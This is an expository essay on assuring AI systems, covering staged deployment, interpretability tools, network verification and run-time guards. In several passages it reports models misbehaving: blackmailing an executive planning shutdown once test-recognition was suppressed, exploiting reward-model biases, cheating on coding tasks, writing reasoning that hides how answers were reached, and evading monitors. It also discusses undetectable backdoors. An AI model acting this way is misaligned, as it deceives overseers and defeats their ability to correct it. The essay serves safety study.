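Restriction works best when it applies to actions. A bank can tell its chatbot to discuss only mortgages, but customers can still type anything. If the chatbot isn't connected to anything that can move money, it can't move any, whatever they type. Ordinary software can enforce that limit, and engineers can check the software without understanding the network. AISI has drawn the same lesson, and will now require a positive reason for giving agents internet access and set finer limits on what they can reach. Such limits can make agents less useful, because their usefulness depends largely on what they can reach.

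Monitoring is less dependable. AISI contained its incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier. General security monitoring caught it, because AISI had no monitoring on the test itself. AISI is now adding monitoring that can block actions as they happen. Such monitors may read a model's reasoning, and Järviniemi and colleagues warn that bad reasoning can mislead the monitors. In a similar incident at Anthropic, the company's monitor would probably not have raised an alarm, because the model had written that its targets were simulated.

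Widening use in stages has one real advantage over laboratory tests, which is that the users are real and there is no test to recognise. It also limits the damage from surprises. Suppose a system has handled a million requests without failure, so that its failure rate on that mix is probably below three per million. The developer now admits a new group of users whose requests make up a share $\varepsilon$ of the total. The clean record gives no information about those requests, and in the worst case every one of them fails, so the overall rate could be as high as

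$$(1-\varepsilon)\frac{3}{n} + \varepsilon.$$

With $\varepsilon$ at 0.1 per cent, that is about 1,003 failures per million requests. A service with ten million requests a week could have 10,000 failures in the first week, which may be tolerable if a failure is a wrongly calculated refund that somebody can correct. Bloomfield and Rushby likewise accept learning by doing for new technology where some failures are acceptable, but say it does not directly apply where the harm would be irreversible. For those cases they suggest using the same methods to detect near misses early enough to impose controls.

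Staging also depends on the system staying the same from one stage to the next. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and admits that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". Permissions granted to one model after months of good behaviour tend to pass immediately to its successor, which can do more with them.

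## Looking inside the network

Counting failures, searching for rare inputs and widening use in stages are ways to judge a system by its behaviour. An engineer can also read a thrust-reverser program and find a misplaced bracket before it makes the reversers open in flight. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability want something similar for neural networks. They try to explain a network's behaviour by the computations inside it, without giving up deep learning.

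### What "black box" can mean

People call networks black boxes for at least five reasons, and each has a different remedy.

| Complaint | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Outsiders cannot examine the network | Publish the parameters or give inspectors access |
| Anyone can read the parameters, but nobody understands them | Explain what the computations do |
| No part of the network corresponds to a requirement | Link requirements to parts, as certifiers ask for ordinary code |
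| No theory predicts what the network will do with a new input | Find a theory that does, and test it |
| The tester looks only at inputs and outputs | Examine the structure too |

Access to a network's insides depends on law and commerce. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software for tracing computations in models whose parameters anyone can download, but outsiders can't use it on Claude because Anthropic keeps Claude's parameters private. Russell complains that a network's parameters are unintelligible. Butler and Finelli use "black box" to mean testing that ignores a program's structure. They warn that examining the structure may not reduce the amount of testing needed. Their voting programs are an example, because nobody could show that the programs failed independently.

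A programmer can read every line of a conventional chess program and still have to run it to find out which move it will make. But the programmer can show that it will never move a bishop like a rook, because the code generates only legal moves. Assurance requires a theory that covers the harm in question, but the rest of the system's behaviour can remain unexplained. Making a network's parts intelligible therefore helps the case for safety only as far as it leads to such a theory.

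### Finding the features

A language model splits text into words and word fragments called tokens, and passes each one through a stack of layers. At every layer, the model's state is a long list of numbers called activations. The model's individual units, or neurons, are hard to study individually because most of them respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept across many neurons and uses each neuron for many concepts.

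Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, got around it by training a more readable component to imitate part of the model. The imitation has a very large number of units, and training penalises it for using many of them at once. If $y$ is the output of the original part and $\hat{y}$ is the imitation's output, training reduces

$$\|\hat{y} - y\|^2 + \lambda \times (\text{penalty for active units}),$$

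added up over all the layers. The number $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy to trade for simplicity. The units that result are called features. The largest imitation of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, had 30 million features, of which only about a hundred are active on a typical token.

Researchers label a feature by reading the passages that activate it most strongly. If those passages are all about Texas, they label the feature "Texas". These labels are rough. For example, one "Texas" feature turned out to respond to passages about law and government in Texas.

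The readable copy is also imperfect. Ameisen and colleagues tested their best copy of a small experimental model on prompts that the original completed correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence. The copy's next token matched the original's half the time. That is a respectable score on the harder cases, but because the two can differ, a guarantee about the copy would not be a guarantee about the original.

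### Tracing a circuit

To study one prompt, the researchers add correction terms that make the copy's output match the original's exactly on that prompt. They also fix the attention pattern, which determines which earlier tokens the model draws information from. They can then calculate how much each feature contributes to each later one. If feature $s$ has activation $a_s$ and the weight from $s$ to feature $t$ is $w_{s \to t}$, the contribution is

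$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t},$$

and the contributions to $t$ add up to its total input. Even a short prompt can produce millions of these links. Removing the least influential features cuts their number by a factor of ten and loses about 20 per cent of the behaviour explained. That still leaves hundreds of features and tens of thousands of links, so people group similar features by hand. The result is called an attribution graph.

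*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) presents such graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model correctly completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have memorised a similar sentence, or first worked out that Dallas is in Texas. In the graph, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to produce "Austin".

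The graph describes the copy, so the researchers tested it by changing activations in the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features, and the model named other state capitals. When the researchers replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". The graph also contained a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model was using a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

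The swap is good evidence that the "Texas" features affect this answer, but other parts of the network may affect it too, and the features may play a different role in other prompts. Some of the agreement between the graph and the experiment is automatic, because the method holds part of the network at fixed values during the test. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's final answer.

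They report that the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in those cases it captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The method also does not explain why the model attends to some tokens and not others. Such partial explanations teach engineers something about the model, but do not yet let them estimate how often it will fail.

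### Searching for a hidden objective

In 2023, Russell told the Senate that language models may be forming their own objectives, and that "we have no way to find out what they are". Anthropic tested a version of this problem in 2025. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit the biases of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. One such bias was in favour of recipes that contain chocolate. Four teams who didn't know the objective then investigated the model. Three had its parameters and training data and found the objective, while the fourth could only converse with the model and didn't find it.

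This success counts against the claim that there is no way to find out. But the successful teams also searched the training data and questioned the model, so interpretability wasn't solely responsible. They also knew they were looking for something. People had planted the objective they found, whereas one that arose by accident might have no documents describing it in the training data.

Lindsey and colleagues later traced how this model worked and found that features representing the reward models' biases were active in every conversation, even when the biases were irrelevant. Suppressing these features cut the probability that the model would start adding an unrequested second poem from about 48 to 12 per cent. In one example of the chocolate habit, the model answered "chocolate" when asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup. Most of the influence on that answer came through ordinary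 cooking features, so an auditor who looked only at the bias features would have missed the main cause.

### Words that a model is ready to say

A newer method doesn't require anyone to train and label millions of features. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, ask which words the activations at a given layer make the model more likely to say, now or later. They calculate

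$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}}{\partial h_\ell}\right],$$

where $h_\ell$ is the activations at layer $\ell$ and $h_{\text{final}}$ is the activations at the last layer, for the same token or a later one. The derivative measures how much a small change at the first place alters the second, and the average runs over a thousand texts. Multiplying a model's current activations by $J_\ell$, then applying the model's usual last step for choosing a word, gives a ranked list of words. The researchers call this the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for such a table of derivatives.

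The words often appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Claude completes "the number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. Replacing the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the predicted answer 54 per cent of the time in Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent in the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. *J-Space*, an article by an outside author, reproduces a small example on an open model.

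Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that these word patterns make up a small part of a model's activity but have a large effect on its reasoning. In a test on 90 questions, the researchers found each intermediate concept by another method and split its representation into a part made of word patterns and the rest. The word patterns accounted for 10 to 15 per cent of the variation, and swapping them changed 61 per cent of answers as predicted. Swapping the rest changed 28 per cent, and only 6 per cent when the researchers stopped the change from spreading back into the word patterns. They also found that removing the patterns brought performance on multi-step reasoning close to zero but left the model fluent and able to answer multiple-choice questions.

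That fluency is a problem for anyone hoping to catch bad behaviour this way. When the researchers gave Claude a Spanish passage and swapped its internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French", it said that the language was French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it. But it still continued the passage in Spanish when asked. Practised skills can bypass the patterns that the lens reads, and a harmful habit might do so too if training had reinforced it enough.

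The method has already shown that a model can pass a safety test partly because it recognises the test. In one scenario, an email assistant learns that the executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Sonnet 4.5 attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, which by the rule of three would put the rate below about 1.7 per cent. But the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" while the model was still reading the emails. The researchers removed the patterns for such words and ran the scenario again. The share of runs in which the model wrote that it was in a test fell from 71 to 3 per cent, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180, or about 7 per cent. The 7 per cent may not be the true rate in a real office either, because removing the patterns puts the network in a state it would not normally enter.

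Gurnee and colleagues also examined a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. On 40 ordinary coding requests, words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" appeared in the lens as the model began its answer, and almost never in a normal version. However, the words already appeared when the model had been trained only on documents describing such cheating, before the training in which it learned to cheat. The lens may have given an early warning, or it may have picked up the subject of the documents. An auditor would need to investigate the model's behaviour to tell which.

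### Reading the reasoning that a model writes

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a person or another program can monitor it for signs of trouble. This is much easier than interpreting activations, but it relies on the written reasoning accurately reflecting how the model reached its answer. Lindsey and colleagues found a case where it didn't. Given a target answer to a maths problem, Claude 3.5 Haiku worked backwards from it and made up an intermediate result that would lead there, but to a monitor the written reasoning would have looked like an ordinary calculation.

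Models can also take some steps without writing them down. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to work out $3^2 - 2$ while copying a sentence about a painting. The lens showed "nine" and then "seven", but the model wrote only the sentence. Given $(4 + 17) \times 2 + 7$, Opus 4.5 worked out 21 and then 42 before reaching 49, again without writing either number. A model has a fixed number of layers in which to do this for each token, so a plan with hundreds of steps probably has to appear somewhere in its writing, though not necessarily in a form that a monitor can understand.

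Developers can make this worse by accident. If they train a model to avoid reasoning that sets off the monitor, it can learn to leave out the suspicious sentences but keep the behaviour. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its model's written reasoning had become harder to monitor. A safety argument that depends on readable reasoning therefore has to be checked again for each new model, even if the monitor hasn't changed.

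### What a clean scan would be worth

Dario Amodei made the best-known case for interpretability as a safety test in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. In a passage quoted in *Tracing Thought in Language Models*, he says of AI that "this lack of understanding is essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". He wanted a kind of brain scan for AI that could reveal tendencies to deceive or seek power. Developers would scan a model, treat the problem with more training, and scan again, much as doctors use MRI. He set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027.

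A month later, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, published what was in effect a reply, *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. He thinks the tools are useful as one layer of defence among several, but doubts that they, or any other current method, can provide very high reliability. The tools leave part of the network unexplained, so researchers who find no deception can't rule out that it is in that part.

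His team had already reported, in March 2025, that features of the kind described above did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in users' requests. A linear probe is a much simpler tool that uses labelled examples to learn a single boundary through a network's activations. The team gave this feature research a lower priority, and later that year said it was moving away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks, towards methods that measurably help with particular safety problems. A probe can detect problems well but explains very little, so this change also moved the team further from the theory that assurance needs.

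The disagreement is partly about how much a clean scan should change anyone's mind. Suppose there is a probability $p$ that a model is dangerous, the scan misses a fraction $m$ of dangerous models, and safe models always pass. After a clean scan, the probability that the model is dangerous is

$$\frac{pm}{pm + (1 - p)}.$$

If $p$ is 10 per cent and the scan catches a quarter of dangerous models, a clean result lowers the probability to 7.7 per cent. Lindsey and colleagues likewise say of their own method that failing to find a problem would justify only a "very modest update". For a clean result to lower the probability from 10 per cent to one in a million, the scan could miss no more than about one dangerous model in 110,000. Demonstrating that by trial would mean testing the scan on about 330,000 deliberately corrupted models and catching them all. Researchers have built only a small number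 of these, and it is unclear how closely they resemble a model that becomes dangerous by accident.

A scan that finds something is much more useful than one that finds nothing, because developers can check the finding and act on it. But with Amodei's repeated scans, a developer who keeps retraining a model until it passes may select for whatever the scan can't detect, much as repeated attempts at a reliability test eventually produce a lucky pass.

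Testing and inspection also have a theoretical limit. Russell's testimony cites a 2022 paper by Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, which proved that a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that no practical test of the network's behaviour will find. For some simple kinds of network, even a full inspection of the parameters won't reveal it. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, the proofs rule out a scan that works on every network. They concern deliberate sabotage, so they don't show that accidental faults are undetectable.

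### From an explanation to a bound

A risk limit needs a bound, a figure that the failure rate provably doesn't exceed, but an explanation describes what a network usually does. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to derive such bounds from explanations. They trained 151 tiny networks, built like language models, to read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. There are only about 16.8 million possible inputs, so a computer can check them all, and the networks were right 99.92 per cent of the time on average.

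The researchers found that each network picks out the largest number by paying about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the number just below it, then copying the one it attends to most. The copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but the largest number is that small in only about 0.01 per cent of inputs.

They then wrote programs that calculate a figure $C$ from a network's parameters, and proved that $C$ never exceeds the network's true accuracy. An explanation of how the network works shortens the calculation. For example, because the order of the numbers hardly matters, one program checks only sequences with at most three different numbers and assumes the worst about how the others would be arranged.

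| Method | Operations | Accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Split the network into its main circuits | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | about 2 million | 70.2% |

The middle proof takes about one four-millionth of the computation needed to check every case, because it draws on an understanding of how the network works. But it guarantees only that the error rate is at most 4.7 per cent, nearly 60 times the true rate of 0.08 per cent.

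The loss comes from the parts of the network that look like noise. When researchers deleted one such part, the position-dependent part of the attention calculation, average accuracy was practically unchanged at 99.93 per cent. But that result doesn't justify leaving the part out of a proof, which must cover the case where all the unexplained parts push the answer in the worst possible direction at once. One cruder method of bounding their combined effect gave a proof that guaranteed only about three correct answers in a million, while random guessing would get one in 64 right.

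These networks have a single layer. In a deeper network, the worst cases for each layer can multiply. If each of 50 layers could double an error, the proof would have to allow for an error $2^{50}$ times as large, about a thousand trillion, even if errors stayed small in practice. Gross and colleagues identify this compounding as a main obstacle to using their method.

Compact proofs are already useful for judging explanations, though. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends them for this and cites later work on the method by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025). An explanation of a network can sound convincing and be wrong, but an accurate and simple one should give a tighter bound from a shorter proof, and a computer can check both.

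Another approach is to extract a program from the network and run that program instead. In *Opening the AI Black Box* (2024), Michaud, Tegmark and colleagues trained small networks on 62 simple tasks, such as adding binary numbers. Their software simplified each network, rewrote its internal states as whole numbers or bits, and searched for formulas that reproduced the changes from one state to the next. It produced a correct Python program for 32 of the tasks. This is a small-scale version of Tegmark's plan for deep learning, in which a network learns how to do a task and ordinary code then does it. Noise left in the network no longer matters, because nobody deploys the network. So far, however, the method has worked on tasks that a programmer could have coded directly, and people mostly use deep learning for tasks that nobody knows how to code by hand.

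Both projects also used tasks with an exact right answer. To prove that a chatbot never deceives its users, someone would first have to define deception as precisely as "the largest of four numbers", and a complete map of the network's circuits would not provide that definition.

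## Proving properties of a network, or guarding it

Gross and colleagues used explanations of their tiny networks to shorten proofs about them. In most work on verifying networks, a computer uses no such explanation. It treats the trained network as a long formula and tries to prove that the formula can never give a forbidden output. If that is too hard, engineers can keep the network without proving anything about it and put a small conventional program between it and the world, so that the proof only has to cover the program.

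### Every input in a region

Formal verification of a network starts with a region $X$ of possible inputs and a set $Y$ of permitted outputs. If $f$ is the network, the task is to prove that

$$f(x) \in Y \quad \text{for every } x \in X.$$

A proof covers every input in $X$, including any that an opponent might search for, while testing tries only some of them. The proof doesn't depend on how often each input occurs, so it still holds under any distribution shift that stays inside $X$.

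Take an invented network with two inputs, $x$ and $y$, each between 0 and 1. Two hidden neurons calculate

$$a = \max(0,\; x-y), \qquad b = \max(0,\; y-x),$$

and a third adds them to give the output $z = a + b$. The "max" works as a switch, which lets positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. Many real networks use the same switch. The requirement is that $z$ never exceeds 1.5.

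The method that needs the least computation tracks the range of each quantity through the network. Since $x-y$ lies between −1 and 1, $a$ and $b$ each lie between 0 and 1, so the method puts $z$ between 0 and 2. This range is too wide to prove the requirement, even though the requirement is true, because the method adds the largest $a$ to the largest $b$, and the two can never be positive together. Splitting the problem into cases according to which input is larger fixes this.

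| Quantity | Without splitting | If $x \ge y$ | If $x < y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 |
| $b$ | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| $z$ | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

In both cases $z$ is at most 1, which proves the requirement. If the limit had been 0.9, the search would have ended with a counterexample, such as $x = 1$ and $y = 0$.

Exact answers take a lot of computation because each switch can double the number of cases. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) explains that, apart from the switches, a network of this kind is linear arithmetic, which computers handle easily. But 300 switches allow up to $2^{300}$ combinations, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros. Verification tools use ranges that are quick to compute where they can, and split a case only when the ranges are too loose to settle the question. This often works, but nobody can guarantee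 in advance that it will for a particular network.

### From 300 neurons to 138 million parameters

The best-known success concerns ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. A prototype used 45 small networks of 300 neurons each. Each network has five inputs, which describe the positions and movements of the two aircraft, and five outputs, which score the possible pieces of advice. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) verified properties of these networks, which were about ten times larger than earlier methods could analyse. One property is that a network must not report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

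The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on an annual contest in which each tool had 116 seconds for each of 186 combinations of network and property. Three tools settled all 186, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to the other 47. But the proofs cover only one piece of advice at a time. They don't show whether the aircraft then stay apart, because that depends on how the aircraft fly, which the network's formula doesn't include.

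The largest network in the contest is an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and some of the problems about it allow only one pixel to change. Russell's chain-link fence would have a trillion links, about 7,000 times the number of parameters in that network. The contest's dedicated problems on transformers, the design used in language models, involve far smaller networks, with at most 76,000 parameters and two or three layers, because their proposers deliberately made them shallow and narrow. These networks label only about 60 per cent of ordinary test images correctly.

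A large number of inputs can make a network hard to verify, as can its size. Two tools settled 20 of 21 problems about image generators with up to 68 million parameters, but each generator takes only five numbers as input, while the 138-million-parameter classifier takes about 150,000.

Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, though this makes it somewhat less accurate. One such network labels 84 per cent of small test photographs correctly. For 66 per cent of the photographs, a tool proved that the label would stay correct if every colour value changed by up to 2 steps out of 255. A similar network, trained to withstand changes of up to 8 steps, labels 57 per cent correctly, and the tool proved this for 35 per cent at that larger range.

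The tools also make mistakes. In the main track, the organisers recorded 94 wrong or unsupported answers from the tool that came fourth. They recorded none from the runner-up, although its two developers had a language model, Anthropic's Claude, write the code over two months. Many tools also assume exact arithmetic, whereas a computer running the network rounds numbers. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require each tool to output a proof that a separate program can check, which would make it much less important who or what wrote the tool.

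### Writing down what is forbidden

Even with faster tools, engineers would still need a precise property to prove. ACAS Xu is unusually convenient because its inputs are physical quantities, so an engineer can write "straight ahead and approaching" as ranges of angle and speed. A picture of a runway has no such description, so for image networks researchers usually settle for proving robustness, which means that small changes to a particular picture don't change the answer. Bloomfield and Rushby object that users need accurate perception. Robustness doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a network that called every picture a runway would be perfectly robust.

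Language is harder still. One set of problems in the contest comes from researchers worried about chatbots that hide the fact that they are machines or give harmful medical advice. They took sentences that people might type, reworded each one in many ways, and used a language model to turn every version into a list of 30 numbers. The input region is the smallest box that contains all the versions of a sentence. A small network sorts sentences into two classes, and the tools must prove that it puts every point in the box into the correct class. The tools proved this for 418 of the 1,080 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662.

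Neither result has a clear meaning for a real conversation. A box in 30 dimensions has more than a billion corners, so large parts of it are far from any of the rewordings, and a counterexample may not correspond to any sentence. A proof doesn't cover the language model that produced the numbers, or rewordings outside the box. The small network only classifies sentences and doesn't write the chatbot's reply, so even 1,080 proofs wouldn't show that the reply was safe.

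To verify the reply, someone would have to define which replies are harmful. The same dose of a painkiller can be sensible for an adult and dangerous for a baby, so the definition depends on facts about the patient that may not appear in the conversation. A developer could let a second network decide which replies are harmful, but the proof would then show only that the second network labels all of the first network's replies harmless. As with describing a runway, the difficulty comes from the task, not from deep learning.

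### Checking each action as it happens

Guarding a network is easier than verifying it, because a guard checks only the action the system is about to take, not every action it could take. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that anyone can currently understand a network well enough to assure it. They would trust the network as little as possible and rely on a conventional component that can overrule it. The F3269 standard for unmanned aircraft already gives guidance on this approach, which is usually called run-time assurance.

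Their simplest example is an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays inside a permitted block of airspace. A network flies it. The guard needs only an ordinary navigation system, which gives the aircraft's position, and an ordinary guidance system to turn it back. Suppose a drone is flying towards the boundary at 20 metres a second, the guard takes one second to react, and the drone can slow down by 4 metres a second every second. With speed $v$, reaction time $t$ and deceleration $d$, it needs

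$$vt + \frac{v^2}{2d} = 20 + \frac{400}{8} = 70 \text{ metres}$$

to stop, so the guard has to take over at least 70 metres from the boundary. An engineer can check that rule, and the few lines of code that apply it, without knowing anything about the network. The developer could replace the network next month and the argument would still hold, unlike a record of clean test hours.

This works because the drone has a safe action available when the guard intervenes. A reactor can likewise shut down, but a car that stops dead on a motorway replaces one hazard with another.

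### Failures that happen together

As with a reactor's backup tubes, multiplying the failure rates of a network and its guard gives the rate at which both fail together only if the failures are independent. Suppose one use in 100 is hard, and each component fails on a tenth of the hard uses and never on the rest. Each then fails once in 1,000 uses overall, so multiplying predicts that both fail together once in a million uses. But even if their failures are independent within the hard uses, both fail on one hard use in 100, which is one use in 10,000, or a hundred times the predicted rate.

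In a common-cause failure, several components fail together because they share a fault or a trigger. In a reactor, the cause might be a bad batch of steel. In software, it can be that part of the problem is difficult, so programmers working independently get the same part wrong.

The classic evidence against assuming that separately written programs fail independently is Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification. Each version had to handle 200 typical inputs correctly to enter the experiment, and a simulation then ran every version on a million inputs. The versions were individually very reliable, but two or more failed on the same input substantially more often than independence would predict. Knight and Leveson rejected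 independence at the 99 per cent confidence level. They tested only one program, and extra versions can still help, but an engineer can't calculate how much by multiplying the versions' failure rates.

Cost used to limit this technique, since five versions cost about five times as much as one. According to the Shape of Code blog post *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), language models have made extra versions cheap, and people are experimenting with the technique again. Five versions written by the same language model probably share more mistakes than five written by different students. Separately built networks share weaknesses too. The attack on KataGo, for example, also worked on other Go programs.

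Engineers can sometimes show that two components fail roughly independently, but not when failure rates are very low, because joint failures would be too rare to measure.

### A guard that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a case in which multiplying probabilities is justified. The main channel can be complicated and fail now and then, but the guard must be so simple and so thoroughly analysed that it may well contain no faults.

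Let $p$ be the probability that the main channel fails on a randomly chosen use, and $q$ the probability that the guard is imperfect, meaning that it would fail on at least one possible use. The system fails only when both components fail. If the guard is perfect, that never happens. If the guard is imperfect, assume the worst, which is that it fails every time the main channel does. Then

$$P(\text{system fails}) \le p \times q.$$

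With $p$ at one in 1,000 and $q$ at one in 100, the system fails at most once in 100,000 uses. Multiplying $p$ by $q$ is safe here because a hard input can't make a perfect guard imperfect. It wouldn't be safe to multiply the failure rates of two ordinary components, since a hard input can make them more likely to fail together.

The network's failure rate and the guard's chance of being perfect need different kinds of evidence. By the rule of three, about 3,000 trials without a failure support a failure rate of one in 1,000 for the network. Engineers support the guard's figure by keeping the program short, reading it and proving things about it. Testing the whole system to one in 100,000 would take 300,000 trials without a failure. A network can serve as the main channel, which needs only a modest failure rate, but it can't easily serve as the guard, because nobody can claim that a trained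 network is probably perfect.

The bound allows an average of ten failures in a million uses. That average combines a 99 per cent chance of no failures with a 1 per cent chance that the guard is flawed, in which case it could let through about 1,000. Every copy of the system has the same guard, so running more copies doesn't spread the risk. If the harm must never happen, and the system will run long enough for the main channel to fail many times, the relevant figure is the 1 per cent chance that the guard is flawed.

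Nobody knows $p$ and $q$ exactly, and the doubts about them can be linked. Suppose an assessor thinks it equally likely that the engineers understood the hazards well or badly. If they understood them well, $p$ is one in 10,000 and $q$ is one in 1,000. If they understood them badly, $p$ is 19 in 10,000 and $q$ is 19 in 1,000. The averages are still one in 1,000 and one in 100, but the average of the product is about one in 55,000, nearly twice the earlier answer of one in 100,000. *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand*, by Littlewood and Povyakalo, looks for conservative bounds that hold despite such doubts.

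Some guards are too complicated for anyone to believe they are perfect. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, consider one that is only "quasi-perfect". If a guard without serious faults still fails on up to one use in a million, for example, the bound rises by at most that amount, which hardly matters next to one in 100,000.

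"Perfect" here means that the guard always meets its requirements, which doesn't guarantee safety if the requirements are flawed. The flight-control software on the 737 MAX met its requirements and still contributed to two fatal crashes.

### Guards that have to recognise things

The drone's guard is easy to assure because a position is just a few numbers, but a self-driving car needs information about pedestrians, lanes and traffic lights. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore separate perception, which builds a picture of the surroundings, from action, which decides what to do. Conventional software can check an action by calculating braking distances. But if it uses the network's own picture, and that picture leaves out a pedestrian, the software can approve an action that hits the pedestrian.

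A self-driving Uber killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona in 2018. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software then switched between classifying her as a vehicle, "other", a bicycle and unknown, and never determined which way she was moving. A guard that relied on those classifications would have had the same errors in its input.

The guard can instead have its own simpler sensing, such as a radar that triggers the brakes when something is close ahead. Engineers can assure a device like that, but it is crude. If it can't tell a cardboard box from a child, it will brake hard for both. Bloomfield and Rushby cite American Automobile Association tests in which current automatic brakes helped somewhat with rear-end collisions and not at all with sideways collisions at junctions.

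Their compromise borrows from nuclear plants, where a limitation system is meant to bring a reactor back within safe bounds before the shutdown system has to act. In a car, the middle layer could also use deep learning, with its own sensors and a simpler task. It would only need to keep a wide margin around anything solid, without telling a cyclist from a pram. Suppose the main network gets into danger once in 1,000 hours and the middle layer resolves nine cases out of ten. The emergency brake then acts once in 10,000 hours, which passengers may tolerate. If the middle layer works less well than hoped, passengers get more sudden stops, but the safety argument still depends on the brake.

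That argument covers only the dangers the brake can detect and prevent. One American study that Bloomfield and Rushby mention sorted car accidents into 37 categories. Where the only possible guard uses deep learning, they claim modest assurance at best. Sometimes it is better to change the vehicle's task. For example, a driverless shuttle bus on its own fenced track doesn't need to recognise pedestrians.

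### Language models

Some work by language models is easy to guard because ordinary software can check the result. A model can write a program, and a conventional verification tool can check whether it meets a formal specification. If it doesn't, the model gets the error report and tries again. Unlike repeated safety scans, repeated attempts are harmless if the tool is sound, because a program that violates the specification never passes. The method stops working when the tool can't analyse a design. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an aeroplane with different left and right sides, which an aerodynamic simulator might be unable to analyse.

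Engineers can also guard a model's actions if its job is narrow. Suppose a model pays a company's bills. A short program could block any payment that would take the day's total above £500 or go to someone not on an approved list. That program could plausibly be free of errors, and it would cap the company's losses however strangely the model behaved. But it wouldn't detect a fraudulent invoice from an approved supplier.

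Bloomfield and Rushby concede that the approach gives only weak assurance for a general-purpose model, because nobody can list the hazards without knowing the use. In their example, somebody asks a model to rewrite a passage, and the request can be word for word the same whether the person is improving their English or disguising plagiarism. No conventional program can tell the difference, so the guard would need a description of the user's situation, which would have to come from another learned system or from the model itself.

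They also argue that language models work by statistical association and have no model of the world. That claim looks too strong given the experiment that swapped "Texas" for "California" inside Claude. But the case for guards doesn't depend on it, because a guard needs a model of the situation that somebody has assured, and nobody has assured the one inside a language model.

A developer may use a second network to filter a chatbot's replies. Suppose the chatbot gives a harmful reply to one request in 1,000, and the filter misses one harmful reply in 100. On ordinary requests, the pair may let through a harmful reply to about one request in 100,000, which the developer can check by counting. But the two-channel bound doesn't apply, because the filter is also a network. Anyone who finds a wording that gets past both networks can use it as often as they like.

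## Building AI from parts whose meaning is known

A chatbot is hard to guard because the only components that can evaluate its replies are also neural networks. Russell would rather not build systems that need such a guard. In Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, he defines well-founded AI as AI whose makers rigorously understand how it works, what it knows, "what it wants, and what it will do". In the method outlined in his slides *Safe AI*, developers write knowledge in a language with a defined meaning, such as a probabilistic programming language, and derive the properties of the whole system from its components and how they fit together.

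### A program for an alarm

A probabilistic program describes how the world could have produced an observation, and gives a probability wherever chance comes in. The computer then works backwards from the observation to its likely causes. This invented program concerns a chemical tank that sometimes overheats:

```
Hot   ~ Boolean(0.001)
Fault ~ Boolean(0.01)
Alarm ~ if Fault then Boolean(0.5)
        else if Hot then Boolean(0.99)
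        else Boolean(0.001)
```

Each line gives the chance that something is true. The tank is too hot in one check out of 1,000, and the sensor is faulty in one out of 100. A faulty sensor sounds the alarm half the time, whatever the temperature. A working sensor catches 99 per cent of overheating and gives a false alarm once in 1,000 checks. The program also assumes that heat doesn't cause faults.

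| Tank and sensor | Per million checks | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Hot, sensor working | 990 | 980 |
| Hot, sensor faulty | 10 | 5 |
| Normal, sensor faulty | 9,990 | 4,995 |
| Normal, sensor working | 989,010 | 989 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 6,969 |

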